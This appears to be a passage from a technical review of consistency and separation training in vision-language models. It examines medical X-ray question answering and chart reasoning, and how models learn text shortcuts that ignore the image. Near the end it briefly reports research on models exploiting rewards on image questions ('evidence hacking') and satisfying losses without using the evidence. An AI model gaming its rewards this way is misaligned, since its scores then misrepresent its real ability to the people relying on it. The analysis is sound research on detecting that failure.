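With λ = 1 and 500 labelled pairs of wordings, the model did not collapse. On 158 test questions, half with the answer "yes", it answered "Yes" 76 times and "No" 82 times. The flip rate, the share of questions on which a rewording changed the answer, fell from 14.6% (23 questions) to 4.4% (7 questions). The average difference in margin between wordings fell from 1.63 to 0.33. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, but this is a difference of only three answers and could easily be chance. On 250 balanced questions about X-rays from a Spanish hospital, which the model had not trained on, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and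 accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

The choice of layers mattered less than the autoencoder result suggested. On a separate validation set, training layers 0 to 10 and training a random block of five layers each reduced the margin differences more than training layers 15 to 19 did.

The task loss rules out a constant "Yes", but a model may still be able to ignore the image when a question names a finding that nearly always has the same answer. In the worked example with two wordings, once about 91% of the labels agreed, a constant answer at this setting had a lower loss than a model that used the image but wavered between answers. The same threshold applies to each finding separately. If 95% of the questions about an enlarged heart have the answer "yes", a model can lower its loss by answering "yes" to all of them without using the image, even if the labels are balanced over the whole dataset.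 Neither the flip rate nor accuracy on ordinary questions would reliably reveal this.

### Four categories of answer

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, added a text-only baseline, the model's answer to the same question with the image left out. They call an answer consistent if it is the same for the original question and five rewordings, and image-reliant if it changes when the image is missing. Combining the two tests gives four categories:

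| | Answer changes without the image | Answer stays the same without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to every wording | Ideal | Dangerous |
| Answer varies with the wording | Fragile | Worst |

The test covered five model configurations. Three were versions of MedGemma-4B: the base model, a "targeted" LoRA version trained in layers 15 to 19, and a "full" LoRA version trained in all 34 layers. The other two were LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model from a different family, with and without the same kind of training.

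The questions came from two collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. The 98 MIMIC-CXR questions had about equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, while 81% of the 861 PadChest questions had the answer "yes". LLaVA-Rad's results cover only 78 of the MIMIC-CXR questions and 732 of the PadChest questions. The last column of the table is the sum of the Dangerous and Worst shares, which is the share of all answers that stayed the same without the image.

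| Model and dataset | Flip rate | Ideal | Fragile | Dangerous | Worst | Unchanged without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma base, MIMIC | 42.9% | 31.6% | 13.3% | 25.5% | 29.6% | 55.1% |
| MedGemma targeted, MIMIC | 20.4% | 21.4% | 13.3% | 58.2% | 7.1% | 65.3% |
| MedGemma full, MIMIC | 4.1% | 17.3% | 2.0% | 78.6% | 2.0% | 80.6% |
| LLaVA-Rad base, MIMIC | 30.8% | 3.9% | 16.7% | 65.4% | 14.1% | 79.5% |
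| LLaVA-Rad LoRA, MIMIC | 21.8% | 21.8% | 10.3% | 56.4% | 11.5% | 67.9% |
| MedGemma base, PadChest | 81.7% | 9.3% | 47.9% | 9.1% | 33.8% | 42.9% |
| MedGemma targeted, PadChest | 43.6% | 2.7% | 25.6% | 53.8% | 18.0% | 71.8% |
| MedGemma full, PadChest | 23.8% | 15.4% | 6.0% | 60.7% | 17.8% | 78.5% |
| LLaVA-Rad base, PadChest | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 98.5% | 0.8% | 99.3% |
| LLaVA-Rad LoRA, PadChest | 25.4% | 29.9% | 5.2% | 44.7% | 20.2% | 64.9% |

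Full LoRA training cut MedGemma's flip rate on MIMIC-CXR from 42.9% to 4.1%, while its Dangerous share tripled. Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that the easiest way for a model to become less sensitive to wording is to learn a text shortcut, and that training all 34 layers gives it the most capacity to do so. However, the base LLaVA-Rad model had the largest reported Dangerous share without any consistency training.

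It is unclear whether these adapters were trained with labels. *Consistent but Dangerous* describes their training as minimising the symmetric KL divergence and doesn't mention a task loss. But the same recipe had made MedGemma answer "Yes" to everything, which these adapters did not do. A later paper, *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), describes using a "consistency-accuracy loss" to train a targeted adapter with the same layers and settings. The adapters in the table therefore probably had labels too. If so, the results suggest that a task loss can prevent total collapse without ensuring that the model relies on the image.

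### Why accuracy and confidence hide the fault

On PadChest, a model that always answers "yes" is right 81% of the time. Base LLaVA-Rad scored 82.6% there, with a flip rate of 1.5%. Someone who checked only accuracy and flip rate would choose it over every other configuration in the table, although almost none of its answers changed when the image was missing.

In all four configurations that had any Ideal answers on PadChest, the Dangerous answers were more accurate than the Ideal ones. For the targeted version of MedGemma, 99.6% of the Dangerous answers were right, compared with 26.1% of the Ideal answers and 0.4% of the Fragile ones. Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute this to the large share of "yes" labels, but a further calculation suggests a bigger problem with the questions. With only two possible answers, a wrong answer that changes when the image is removed becomes a right one. The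 accuracy in each category therefore also determines the accuracy without the image:

| Model, on PadChest | Accuracy with the image | Accuracy without the image |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma base | 42.3% | 98.0% |
| MedGemma targeted | 71.7% | 98.3% |
| MedGemma full | 41.5% | 61.8% |
| LLaVA-Rad base | 82.6% | 82.0% |
| LLaVA-Rad LoRA | 61.7% | 96.0% |

Four of the five configurations did better without the X-ray. Always answering "yes" can't reach 98% when 19% of the answers are "no", so the wording of the questions must have revealed most of the "no" answers. In their fine-tuning study, Sadanandan and Behzadan built the "no" questions for PadChest from a label for X-rays with no acute abnormality. If they did the same here, a question about "any acute abnormality" signals "no" and one about a named finding signals "yes".

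The models may also have had trouble reading the images. PadChest files store 16 bits per pixel, while the models expect 8. In the *Predictive Entropy* paper, Sadanandan and Behzadan rescaled the brightness range before converting the files, and the base model scored 78.7% on a PadChest set of the same size. They don't say why this is much higher than the earlier 42.3%, but faulty conversion in the earlier study would explain it. Whatever the cause, the earlier PadChest results are weak evidence about whether consistency training makes a model ignore *useful* images, because most Ideal answers in them were wrong, including all 219 from LLaVA-Rad's LoRA version.

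A model's confidence doesn't reveal the fault either. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured confidence by *entropy*, −Σ p ln p over the two answers, which is low when the model is confident. Across all the models on PadChest, Dangerous answers had lower average entropy than Fragile ones. A hospital that sent only uncertain answers to a radiologist would therefore catch many of the Fragile answers but miss most of the Dangerous ones.

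The *Predictive Entropy* paper recommends such a filter for a different purpose. On PadChest, 8.6% of all the targeted model's answers were wrong and 12.1% flipped under rewording. Among the 80% of answers with the most confidence, only 3.3% were wrong and 5.7% flipped. The filter works because an answer near the boundary between yes and no is more likely to be wrong and more likely to change when the question is reworded. It can't flag an answer that the model confidently takes from the question, and if the question gives the answer away, the error rate won't reveal that the model relied on it.

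### A correlation that is partly arithmetic

Sadanandan and Behzadan report a correlation of −0.89 between flip rate and Dangerous share across the ten rows of the main table, and conclude that consistency tends to trade off against image reliance. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. Only consistent answers can be Dangerous, so a model with a flip rate of 80% can't have a Dangerous share above 20%.

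Suppose that in every model 70% of answers stayed the same without the image, and that this was independent of whether rewording the question changed the answer. The Dangerous share would then be 0.7 × (1 − flip rate), and its correlation with the flip rate would be exactly −1, even though all the models relied on the image to the same degree.

The share of *all* answers that stay the same without the image doesn't have this built-in limit. Its correlation with the flip rate over the same ten rows is −0.83, so the relationship is not just arithmetic. But without the two rows for base MedGemma and base LLaVA-Rad on PadChest, neither of which had consistency training, the correlation weakens to −0.49, which is little evidence with eight data points from five models.

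A better test compares each model before and after training. On MIMIC-CXR, the share of MedGemma's answers that stayed the same without the image rose from 55.1% to 65.3% with targeted LoRA and to 80.6% with full LoRA. For LLaVA-Rad, this share fell from 79.5% to 67.9% and the flip rate also fell, so the model became both more responsive to the image and more consistent across rewordings. On PadChest, training again raised the share for MedGemma and lowered it for LLaVA-Rad.

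These MIMIC-CXR samples are small, so the changes for LLaVA-Rad (nine answers out of 78) and targeted LoRA (ten out of 98) could each be due to chance. The rise for full LoRA (25 out of 98) is much harder to explain that way.

Accuracy can also vary with the random seed. Sadanandan and Behzadan trained five targeted adapters that differed only in their seeds, and accuracy on PadChest ranged from 52% to 92%. A result from one adapter may therefore not hold for another trained the same way.

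Even a real rise in unchanged answers has more than one possible explanation. An answer close to the decision boundary can change under almost any disturbance, such as a reworded question or a missing image. Training that moves answers away from the boundary will make them more stable under both, without necessarily reducing the information the model takes from the image.

### What an unchanged answer can mean

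Suppose a model reads every X-ray correctly however the question is worded, and answers "yes" whenever the image is missing. Removing the image would not change its answer to any question whose correct answer is "yes", so the four-category test would label half of its answers on MIMIC-CXR and 81% on PadChest as "Dangerous".

If a model is always right, the share of its answers that stay the same when the image is removed equals the accuracy of its guesses without the image. If it guessed as accurately as the targeted model does on PadChest, 98% of its answers would count as Dangerous. Sadanandan and Behzadan propose flagging any model whose Dangerous share exceeds 50%, so their rule would flag this model even though it makes no errors. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) also cautions that identical answers may reflect true invariance.

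The image can also affect the model's confidence without changing its answer. In one example labelled Dangerous, the targeted model answered "no" both with and without the X-ray, but it gave "yes" a probability of 0.07 with the X-ray and 0.18 without it. On PadChest, the image changed fewer than 1% of base LLaVA-Rad's answers but nearly always affected its output probabilities. The KL divergence between the distributions with and without the image averaged 0.26, and it was below 0.01 for only 0.5% of samples.

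Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that the test is coarse and support it with two others. When they replaced the X-ray with a black image, 97% to 100% of Dangerous answers stayed the same, depending on the model and dataset. When they used other patients' X-rays instead, 78% to 97% of Dangerous answers stayed the same, compared with 26% to 77% of Ideal answers. These results confirm that the first test's result wasn't an artifact of leaving out the image. But a black image contains no more evidence than a missing one, and the right answer for another patient's X-ray is often the same as for the original, especially where 81% of the answers are "yes".

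Swapping one X-ray for another is an informative test only if it accounts for whether the correct answer changes. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) use one replacement X-ray with the same label and another with the opposite label. A model that uses the image should keep its answer for the first and change it for the second.

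### What the flip rate depends on

A single percentage makes the flip rate look more certain than it is. On MIMIC-CXR, the base MedGemma-4B model had a flip rate of 14.6% in the fine-tuning study and 42.9% in *Consistent but Dangerous*. On *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a benchmark of 26,850 chest X-ray questions and their rewordings, the model's flip rate ranges from 6.7% to 18.2%, depending on which questions and rewordings are included.

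One reason is the number of rewordings. If each of K rewordings changed the answer independently with probability q, the share of questions with at least one change would be

1 − (1 − q)ᴷ

For MedGemma-4B, q was 4.8%, which gives an expected flip rate of 13.7% for three rewordings and 21.8% for five. The measured rates were lower, at 12.4% and 18.2%, because changes tend to cluster on the same questions. Two studies can therefore report different flip rates for the same model just because one used more rewordings.

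Some rewordings also change the right answer. "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Can you rule out a pneumothorax?" call for opposite answers, so a model that replies "yes" to one and "no" to the other may be answering both correctly. When Sadanandan and Behzadan had a language model check whether each rewording kept its meaning, it rejected 93.3% of the rewordings that used negation. *Consistent but Dangerous* also used negation among its rewordings, so some of the answers it calls Fragile may be correct responses to a different question.

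This also makes the trained model's consistency look less reassuring. The *Predictive Entropy* paper uses fixed rules to sort the 4,251 rewordings of its PadChest questions, and classifies about a fifth of them, or roughly one per question, as changing or reversing what the question asks. The targeted model still kept the same answer under every rewording for 747 of the 861 questions. If the rules sorted the rewordings correctly, training has probably made the model ignore some reversals as well as harmless changes, which would be excessive invariance. Sadanandan and Behzadan use the sorting only to check that their entropy filter works under different definitions of a flip.

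Even with filtered rewordings, a falling flip rate can accompany better or worse answers. *PSF-Med* gives the following results on PadChest, counted per rewording:

| Version of MedGemma-4B | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.1% | 59.0% |
| Targeted LoRA | 7.5% | 82.1% |
| Full LoRA | 10.3% | 40.0% |

Both adapters made the model more consistent, but one raised its accuracy by 23 points and the other, the full version, lowered it by 19. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that the full version memorised text patterns. It was also less accurate than the base model in the *Predictive Entropy* paper (66.2% against 78.7%), so the drop in accuracy doesn't depend on how they prepared the images.

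### Image use in PSF-Med

*PSF-Med* also tests whether consistency and image use conflict in models that had no consistency training. Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced each X-ray with a blank image, and then with another patient's X-ray. The questions asked whether a finding was present in MIMIC-CXR images, and the accuracy figures cover a subset with verified labels:

| Model | Flip rate | Same answer with a blank image | Different answer with another patient's X-ray | Accuracy |
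|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% | 71.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% | 74.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% | 68.4% |

MedGemma-27B changes its answers least under rewording and also responds least to the image, which fits a trade-off between consistency and use of the image. CheXagent doesn't fit, because it changes its answers most often under rewording but responds to the image less than MedGemma-4B does. There is no clear trend across the three models. MedGemma-27B is also the most accurate, so its answers with the real image may match its answers with a blank one partly because the blank-image answers are often correct.

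In another experiment, MedGemma-4B became more consistent without relying less on the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan did not train the model further, but set the layer-17 feature from their fine-tuning study to zero for every input. The flip rate fell from 15.6% to 10.8%. The share of answers that stayed the same when the image was blank fell from 66.4% to 63.1%, and the share that changed when the image was replaced with another patient's X-ray rose from 30.8% to 32.4%. Accuracy dropped by 1.3 points.

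Both changes in image use are small, but they are in the opposite direction to those a trade-off would produce. Setting one feature to zero removes a particular reaction to wording and leaves most of the model's processing unchanged.

The two papers disagree about what this feature responds to. According to the fine-tuning study, it distinguishes questions about whether a finding is present from questions about ruling it out, and "Does this show pneumothorax?" activates it strongly. *PSF-Med* describes it as a response to formal wording and lists "Does this show X?" among the phrases that barely activate it. The effect of removing the feature doesn't depend on either description, but the explanation for the effect remains uncertain.

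### Outside evidence and proposed remedies

All the results on consistency-trained medical models come from Sadanandan and Behzadan, and no other group appears to have repeated the training. Independent audits of other medical models have found that answers often stay the same when the image is removed or replaced. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, tested seven models, including MedGemma-4B, and found that 57% to 62% of yes/no answers stayed the same when the image was missing, black or mismatched. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports that SlideChat, the system most stable under rewording in a test on microscope slides of tissue, lost no accuracy when the slide was missing. These audits make the reported fault plausible, but they don't show that consistency training causes it.

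Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest rewarding consistency only when the model's answer differs from the one it gives without the image. But if the text-only answer to a yes/no question is right, the only different answer is wrong. On the PadChest questions, the targeted model's text-only answers were right 98% of the time, so the consistency reward would nearly always favour the wrong answer. A penalty based on probabilities could avoid this, because the image can make the model more certain of a correct answer without changing it.

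*Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) proposes a reward for models that reason about images, where the two views are an image and an altered copy. To rule out a constant answer, it makes the consistency bonus depend on correct answers, so always answering "yes" earns nothing on questions whose answer is "no". But a model that correctly guesses the answer from the question alone still earns the full bonus, so this works only if the training questions can't be answered without the image. One way to ensure that is to ask the same question about equal numbers of X-rays with and without the finding.

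## Chart questions with the evidence kept and with it removed

In the medical experiments, both wordings of a question came with the same X-ray, so a model could satisfy the consistency loss without using the image. In *See Less, See Right*, Zhang and colleagues keep the question fixed and change the image. Their method, bi-directional perceptual shaping (BiPS), trains a model to give the same answer as it gives for the full chart when only the relevant evidence is shown, and a different answer when that evidence is missing. They added the second requirement to stop the model from answering from text alone.

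### Two edited copies of each chart

A rectangular crop can't separate one thin curve from others that cross it. Zhang and colleagues therefore used ECD, a collection of synthetic multi-panel charts supplied with the code that draws them. Deleting the code for one curve removes it and leaves everything else in place.

A language model, GPT-5-mini, edited the code. Suppose a figure has four panels, and the question asks which of four regions reached the highest sales in the top-left panel. For the *evidence-preserving* copy, GPT-5-mini blanks the other three panels but keeps all four curves in the top-left one. It is told to leave enough distractors that the remaining picture doesn't give the answer away. For the *evidence-ablated* copy, it deletes the four curves and any labels that reveal their values, but keeps the axes, the legend and the other panels. If it is unsure whether something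 counts as evidence, it deletes that too.

Zhang and colleagues started with 50,000 charts. GPT-5-mini turned the questions into multiple-choice ones and checked the answers against the code, which left about 30,000 questions. They then dropped about 10,000 that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they planned to train, answered correctly in all eight attempts. About 13,000 of the remaining questions had a usable evidence-ablated copy, and about 7,000 of those also had an evidence-preserving copy.

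### A loss for each copy

Let π(· | I, q) be the model's distribution over answers to question q about the full chart I, and let I_pres and I_abl be the two edited copies. The losses are

L_cons = average of min( 1.0, KL( π(· | I, q) ‖ stopgrad π(· | I_pres, q) ) ), counting only correct samples

L_sep = average of min( 0.2, KL( π(· | I, q) ‖ stopgrad π(· | I_abl, q) ) ), counting all samples

Training has two stages, both built on GRPO with a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for correct formatting:

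stage 1 = L_GRPO + 0.01 L_cons

stage 2 = L_GRPO − 0.02 L_sep

The minus sign means that the second stage increases the divergence, until it reaches the cap of 0.2.

In the sales example, suppose the model gives these probabilities:

| Chart shown | Right region | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Evidence-preserving | 0.90 | 0.033 |
| Evidence-ablated | 0.40 | 0.20 |

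The divergence between the full and evidence-preserving charts is 0.154. The stop-gradient holds the evidence-preserving chart's 0.90 fixed, so training reduces the divergence by raising the full chart's 0.70. The divergence between the full and evidence-ablated charts is 0.184, and training increases it by raising the full chart's 0.70 further above the ablated chart's 0.40. This stops when the divergence reaches 0.2, with the full chart at about 0.71.

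A second model might take its answer from the figure's title and give the right region a probability of 0.70 on all three charts. Its consistency loss is zero, which is lower than the first model's. But its separation is also zero, the worst possible value, so the second stage penalises the shortcut, though by only 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 compared with a model that reaches the cap.

### What the ablation supports

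Zhang and colleagues trained several versions of the model with parts of the method left out or changed. The table gives their accuracy, in per cent, on CharXiv, a benchmark of real-world figures, and on two other chart benchmarks:

| Training | CharXiv | ECD-Bench | ChartMuseum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 19.0 | 26.0 |
| GRPO only | 44.3 | 35.6 | 30.8 |
| GRPO with consistency | 47.2 | 36.3 | 31.3 |
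| GRPO with separation | 47.7 | 38.3 | 31.8 |
| Consistency, then separation | 49.4 | 39.9 | 33.5 |
| Both at once | 46.4 | 36.7 | 31.5 |
| Separation, then consistency | 46.8 | 39.2 | 31.3 |
| Random masking instead of code editing | 44.8 | 37.6 | 31.8 |

The consistency loss on its own improved on GRPO by 2.9 points on CharXiv, but by only 0.7 and 0.5 points on the other two benchmarks. Accuracy would probably have fallen if the loss had mainly taught the model to ignore the curves, so that shortcut was not dominant here. The CharXiv result may slightly overstate the benefit, because the loss weights used in training, 0.01 and 0.02, also scored best on CharXiv when Zhang and colleagues tried a range of values. They report a single score for each setting, without error bars.

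Separation helped more than consistency on every benchmark, which fits the idea that separation corrects a fault consistency leaves in place. A simpler explanation may be that the separation stage had more training examples, 13,000 compared with 7,000 for the consistency stage.

The effect of training order is harder to interpret. On CharXiv, using both terms at once or in reverse order gave lower accuracy than using either term alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two terms pull the weights in conflicting directions when combined, and that separation works poorly before the model has learned where to look. Alternatively, consistency training may undo some of the model's reliance on the curves when it comes last. However, the reverse order beat separation alone on ECD-Bench, so we can't tell from these scores which explanation is right.

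Most of the overall improvement comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. The original model averaged 44.3% over eight benchmarks. Training it with GRPO on the chart questions and 39,000 math questions raised this to 50.7%, and BiPS with the same data reached 52.5%. On a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, BiPS had a clearer advantage on CharXiv, scoring 58.1% against 54.3% for GRPO. Reinforcement learning on charts also made the newer model worse at reading text in images, so Zhang and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt on one benchmark to offset this.

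Zhang and colleagues argue that models take the shortcut, but none of these numbers measures it directly. They don't report a text-only baseline or a test with blank images, in the main paper or the appendix. They also don't report how often a trained model still picks the original answer on a chart with the evidence removed, although they had 13,000 such charts.

Zhang and colleagues' two worked cases don't fill the gap. One asks for the highest accuracy on a dataset across four plots. The original model read 94.6% from two of the plots, while the BiPS model read 93.8% and 94.0% and answered correctly. They attribute the original model's error to a tendency to repeat common numbers. But the error came before any training, so it can't show what consistency training teaches.

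### Why consistency alone did little harm

The reward for correct answers is the most obvious protection, because a model that ignores the curves loses reward whenever the text doesn't reveal the answer. The consistency term can add at most 0.01 to the loss for any example, since its weight is 0.01 and its cap is 1.0. In the worked example on yes/no questions, ignoring the input helped only when the consistency weight was large or the labels were lopsided, and neither seems to apply here. But a weight of 0.08 lowered accuracy on CharXiv. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the added terms outweigh GRPO at that weight, but they didn't check whether the model had also stopped using the charts.

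The cap also stops the consistency term from training the model on the examples where its answers disagree most, because once the divergence exceeds 1.0, small changes to the model no longer change the term.

Majority-vote training can teach the model to repeat a wrong answer on both charts. Counting only correct samples prevents this, but lucky guesses still pass the filter, so the model can learn to repeat them. The earlier step that dropped easy questions helps, because it removed any question the original model could always answer from the text.

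The choice of views probably matters too. The evidence-preserving copy has everything needed to answer the question and fewer distractions, so the model should usually answer better from it than from the full chart. The stop-gradient makes that answer the target, much as consistency training against cues uses the answer to the plain prompt as its target.

### PAPO and CHiP

Two earlier methods also train a model to respond differently to a damaged image, but neither selectively removes the evidence needed to answer a particular question. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, introduced PAPO after reviewing 200 errors by a GRPO-trained model and tracing 67% of them to misread images. PAPO masks a random 60% of each image's patches and adds the divergence between the model's answers on the intact and masked images to the objective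 that training maximises.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 58.8% with GRPO and 61.7% with PAPO. On the four benchmarks that depend most on the image, it was 54.1% with GRPO and 59.4% with PAPO. This is indirect evidence that the model used images better with PAPO, but three quarters of the gain on those four comes from one counting benchmark, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%.

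Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, use separation to stop models from describing objects that aren't in the picture. They build on direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one response over another by comparing its probabilities with those of a frozen reference model. Their visual term keeps the response y fixed and compares two images, the true one m and a corrupted one m′:

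L = −ln σ( β ln [ π(y | m) / π_ref(y | m) ] − β ln [ π(y | m′) / π_ref(y | m′) ] )

The loss is low when training has increased the probability of a good description given the true image, relative to its probability given the corrupted one. On one benchmark, 14.1% of responses from the original LLaVA-1.6 model mentioned an object that wasn't there. The full method, which also has finer-grained text terms, reduced this to 4.9%, compared with 9.2% without the visual term.

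The rate depends heavily on how the image is corrupted. Fu and colleagues got 4.9% by adding noise to the image and 5.8% by cropping it. A black image gave 9.4% and an unrelated picture 10.9%, so in those cases the visual term brought no benefit. They explain that when the corrupted image differs too obviously from the original, the two are easy to tell apart and the model learns little from comparing them.

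Wang and colleagues likewise found that a completely black image worked worse than partial masking. They also found that masking the most prominent parts of each picture, as identified by a separate vision model, did no better than random masking. That seems to conflict with BiPS, where targeted deletion beat random masking by 4.6 points on CharXiv. The results probably differ because the vision model wasn't given the question, so the masks covered whatever stood out, whereas GPT-5-mini deleted the evidence for a particular answer.

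### Raising the separation without reading the image better

A separation term measures how much the output changes, not whether it becomes more accurate. PAPO shows how badly this can go wrong. Wang and colleagues compute their term from r, the probability of a response with the intact image divided by its probability with the masked one:

r − ln r − 1

This is zero when the two probabilities are equal, 6.7 when r is 10 and 94.4 when r is 100, and it has no upper limit. A model can increase r by making its response very improbable under masking, even if the response is no better.

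With a weight of 0.02, the 3-billion-parameter model trained normally and averaged 49.9%, compared with 47.9% for GRPO. With a weight of 0.04, it collapsed to 34.4%. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at 0.02, and its reasoning filled with unrelated words, unless Wang and colleagues added a further penalty. Rewarding correct answers throughout training didn't prevent the collapse. Masking the whole image made it happen sooner.

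As the model collapsed, its output became more random on both images, so Wang and colleagues penalise high entropy on both. This stabilised the larger model at a weight of 0.02, but training still failed at 0.04. The penalty also rewards confident answers when the evidence is hidden and the model should be uncertain.

BiPS's cap prevents runaway growth, and its stop-gradient keeps the loss from directly training the model to answer badly on the ablated chart. But a low cap is easy to reach. In the sales example, the model reaches it by giving the right region a probability of 0.71 on the full chart and 0.40 on the ablated one. That region is the most likely answer on both charts, so the model would choose it with or without the curves.

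The gradient reveals another weakness. Let p be the distribution over answers on the full chart and q the fixed one on the ablated chart. If z_a is the score that the model turns into the probability p_a, then below the cap

∂KL/∂z_a = p_a [ ln( p_a / q_a ) − KL(p ‖ q) ]

When p and q are equal, this is zero for every answer. The separation term therefore doesn't push a model that ignores the deleted evidence completely, and only weakly pushes one that nearly ignores it. Otherwise, it enlarges any existing difference. If the model misreads the curves and favours the wrong region, the term pushes it further that way, because separation also counts incorrect samples, and only the reward for correct answers counteracts this.

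A model could also learn to detect deletions instead of reading the evidence. For example, its predictions could become less certain whenever a panel has a legend but no curves, without the model reading curves any better when they are present. Wang and colleagues suspect a similar problem with black images, which they say encourage a model to attend to the image regardless of what it shows. BiPS makes this shortcut harder to learn because its deletions are small, but it doesn't rule it out.

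Part of CHiP's improvement may have a different cause, which is that its descriptions mention less. On a second benchmark, the share of descriptions with invented objects fell from 48.6% to 24.5%, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 61.0% to 57.8%. Ordinary preference training left that second share at 61.0%.

### Successors and independent evidence from 2026

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Deltas*, combine both requirements in one stage. They train the model to answer differently when random parts of the image are masked and alike when the image has mild noise. They warn that a model could satisfy the agreement requirement with a uniform distribution over answers, so they penalise entropy on the noisy and masked images. But a uniform output would gain nothing from the separation term, because it wouldn't change under masking. In their own comparison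 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, their method averaged 69.7% over ten general and medical benchmarks, against 67.2% for PAPO and 65.4% for GRPO.

Gao and colleagues also removed the images or replaced them with blank ones. Accuracy barely dropped for models trained with GRPO, and it rose by 3.5% on one benchmark with DAPO, a variant of GRPO (not the problem set of the same name). The researchers conclude that these models had become "blind reasoners".

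*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result on geometry problems. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO answered about 41% correctly with the images and 10% without them, so it needed them. But when the researchers replaced every *training* image with a grey rectangle and tested with real images, the model still made about half of the usual improvement. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share was nearly four fifths. A model can thus use images at test time even when most of its improvement from training did not depend on them.

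A higher chart benchmark score for BiPS doesn't show that the model learned to read charts better. Ye and colleagues use a stricter test that asks each question about two images, which differ in one fact and have different answers. The model scores only if it gets both right, so a model that ignores the image always scores zero. In two long runs with real images, ordinary accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%, while accuracy on these pairs fell from 45.5% to about 41%. No one appears to have applied such a test to BiPS.

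Rewarding a model for mentioning the evidence is not a safe substitute for such tests. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names "evidence hacking" as one of three ways models exploit rewards on image questions, and reports that noisy keyword-based rewards can introduce new shortcuts.

Ye and colleagues had more success by changing the training questions rather than the loss. They drew labelled points on a grid and asked questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" In one version of the image, the lowest point is at (−1, −1), and in the other it is at (6, −1), so the answer changes from −1 to 6. Other pairs change the image without changing the answer, which trains the model to ignore irrelevant changes.

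Training with ordinary GRPO and no separation term raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.5% to 87.5% on grids more crowded than those it had trained on. Accuracy fell to zero when the test images were hidden. A model trained on grey rectangles for the first 30 steps gained almost nothing, while one trained on the real images for the same number of steps reached 74.0%. A correct answer on this task requires the image, so the model can't earn the correctness reward by changing its output in some unrelated way. The scenes are much simpler than published charts, but the improvement carried over to coordinate-reading tasks built separately from the training data.

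## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to test for the shortcut

The eight cases differ mainly in what the views share and in what discourages a constant output. The table lists each case under its section title.

| Case | What varies between the views | What the views still share | What stops a constant output | Evidence lost | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired-image networks that give every picture the same code | Crop and colours of a photograph | Whatever appears in both crops | In SimSiam, only the predictor and stop-gradient; in other methods, a penalty | Everything, or some directions of the code | Measured |
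| Contrastive training that keeps one easy feature and drops the rest | Crop and colours, video frame, or image against caption | The intended features, plus colours, backgrounds or markers | The codes of other images | Features that are harder to match | Measured, mostly with planted features |
| Robust digit classifiers that miss real changes to the digit | Pixels, up to a fixed distance | The assigned label, and features the allowed changes can't alter | Labels | Strokes that change the digit | Measured against people's answers |
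| Truth probes that settle on the wrong consistent feature | The final "yes" or "no" | The question and any inserted text | The confidence term and normalisation | Whether the statement is true | Measured against labels |
| Language models trained to disregard hints | Whether a suggested answer is present | The question | A frozen copy's answers in BCT and ACT; a weak penalty in RMCT | Correct suggestions | Measured for bare suggestions, inferred for suggestions with reasons |
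| Reasoning models rewarded for agreeing with themselves | Usually only the randomness of each attempt | The whole question | A weak KL penalty | The question, at least in the final answer | Measured |
| Medical image models trained to answer reworded questions alike | The wording | The X-ray and the finding named | Nothing in the first run; labels later | The X-ray | Measured without labels, partly inferred with them |
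| Chart questions with the evidence kept and with it removed | Parts of the chart | The question and the text around the curves | Rewards for correct answers, and the separation term | The curves | Inferred |

Total collapse occurred where little or nothing prevented it. In the other cases, the output kept varying and the model lost something narrower. Six conditions could explain these failures, but none fits every case.

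### Task losses, shared features and skewed labels

A weak or absent task loss is the best predictor of total collapse. SimSiam without its stop-gradient, the medical model trained only for consistency and the reasoning model rewarded by majority vote all had no labels, and each ended up giving the same answer or code for every input. But SimSiam with its stop-gradient also has no labels and usually avoids collapse, so a lack of labels makes collapse possible but not inevitable. Labels also do little to stop a model from ignoring only part of its input. The digit classifiers had a correct label for every original image and still missed strokes that changed the digit.

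More of these narrower losses occur because an unaltered part of the input predicts the answer. In the medical questions, the wording could reveal the answer. In the digit images, the number of bright pixels predicted the label and stayed the same under every change that training allowed.

The truth probes don't quite fit, because the words "Banana" and "Shed" were random and satisfied the loss without predicting the right answer. More accurately, a shared feature can become a shortcut if it satisfies whatever rules out a constant output. With a task loss, it has to predict the labels. In contrastive training, it has to distinguish one image from another, and for a truth probe, almost any yes/no property works. If nothing rules out a constant output, the model can satisfy the loss without using any feature. This still doesn't cover the hints, where the model stops using the part of the input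 that varies.

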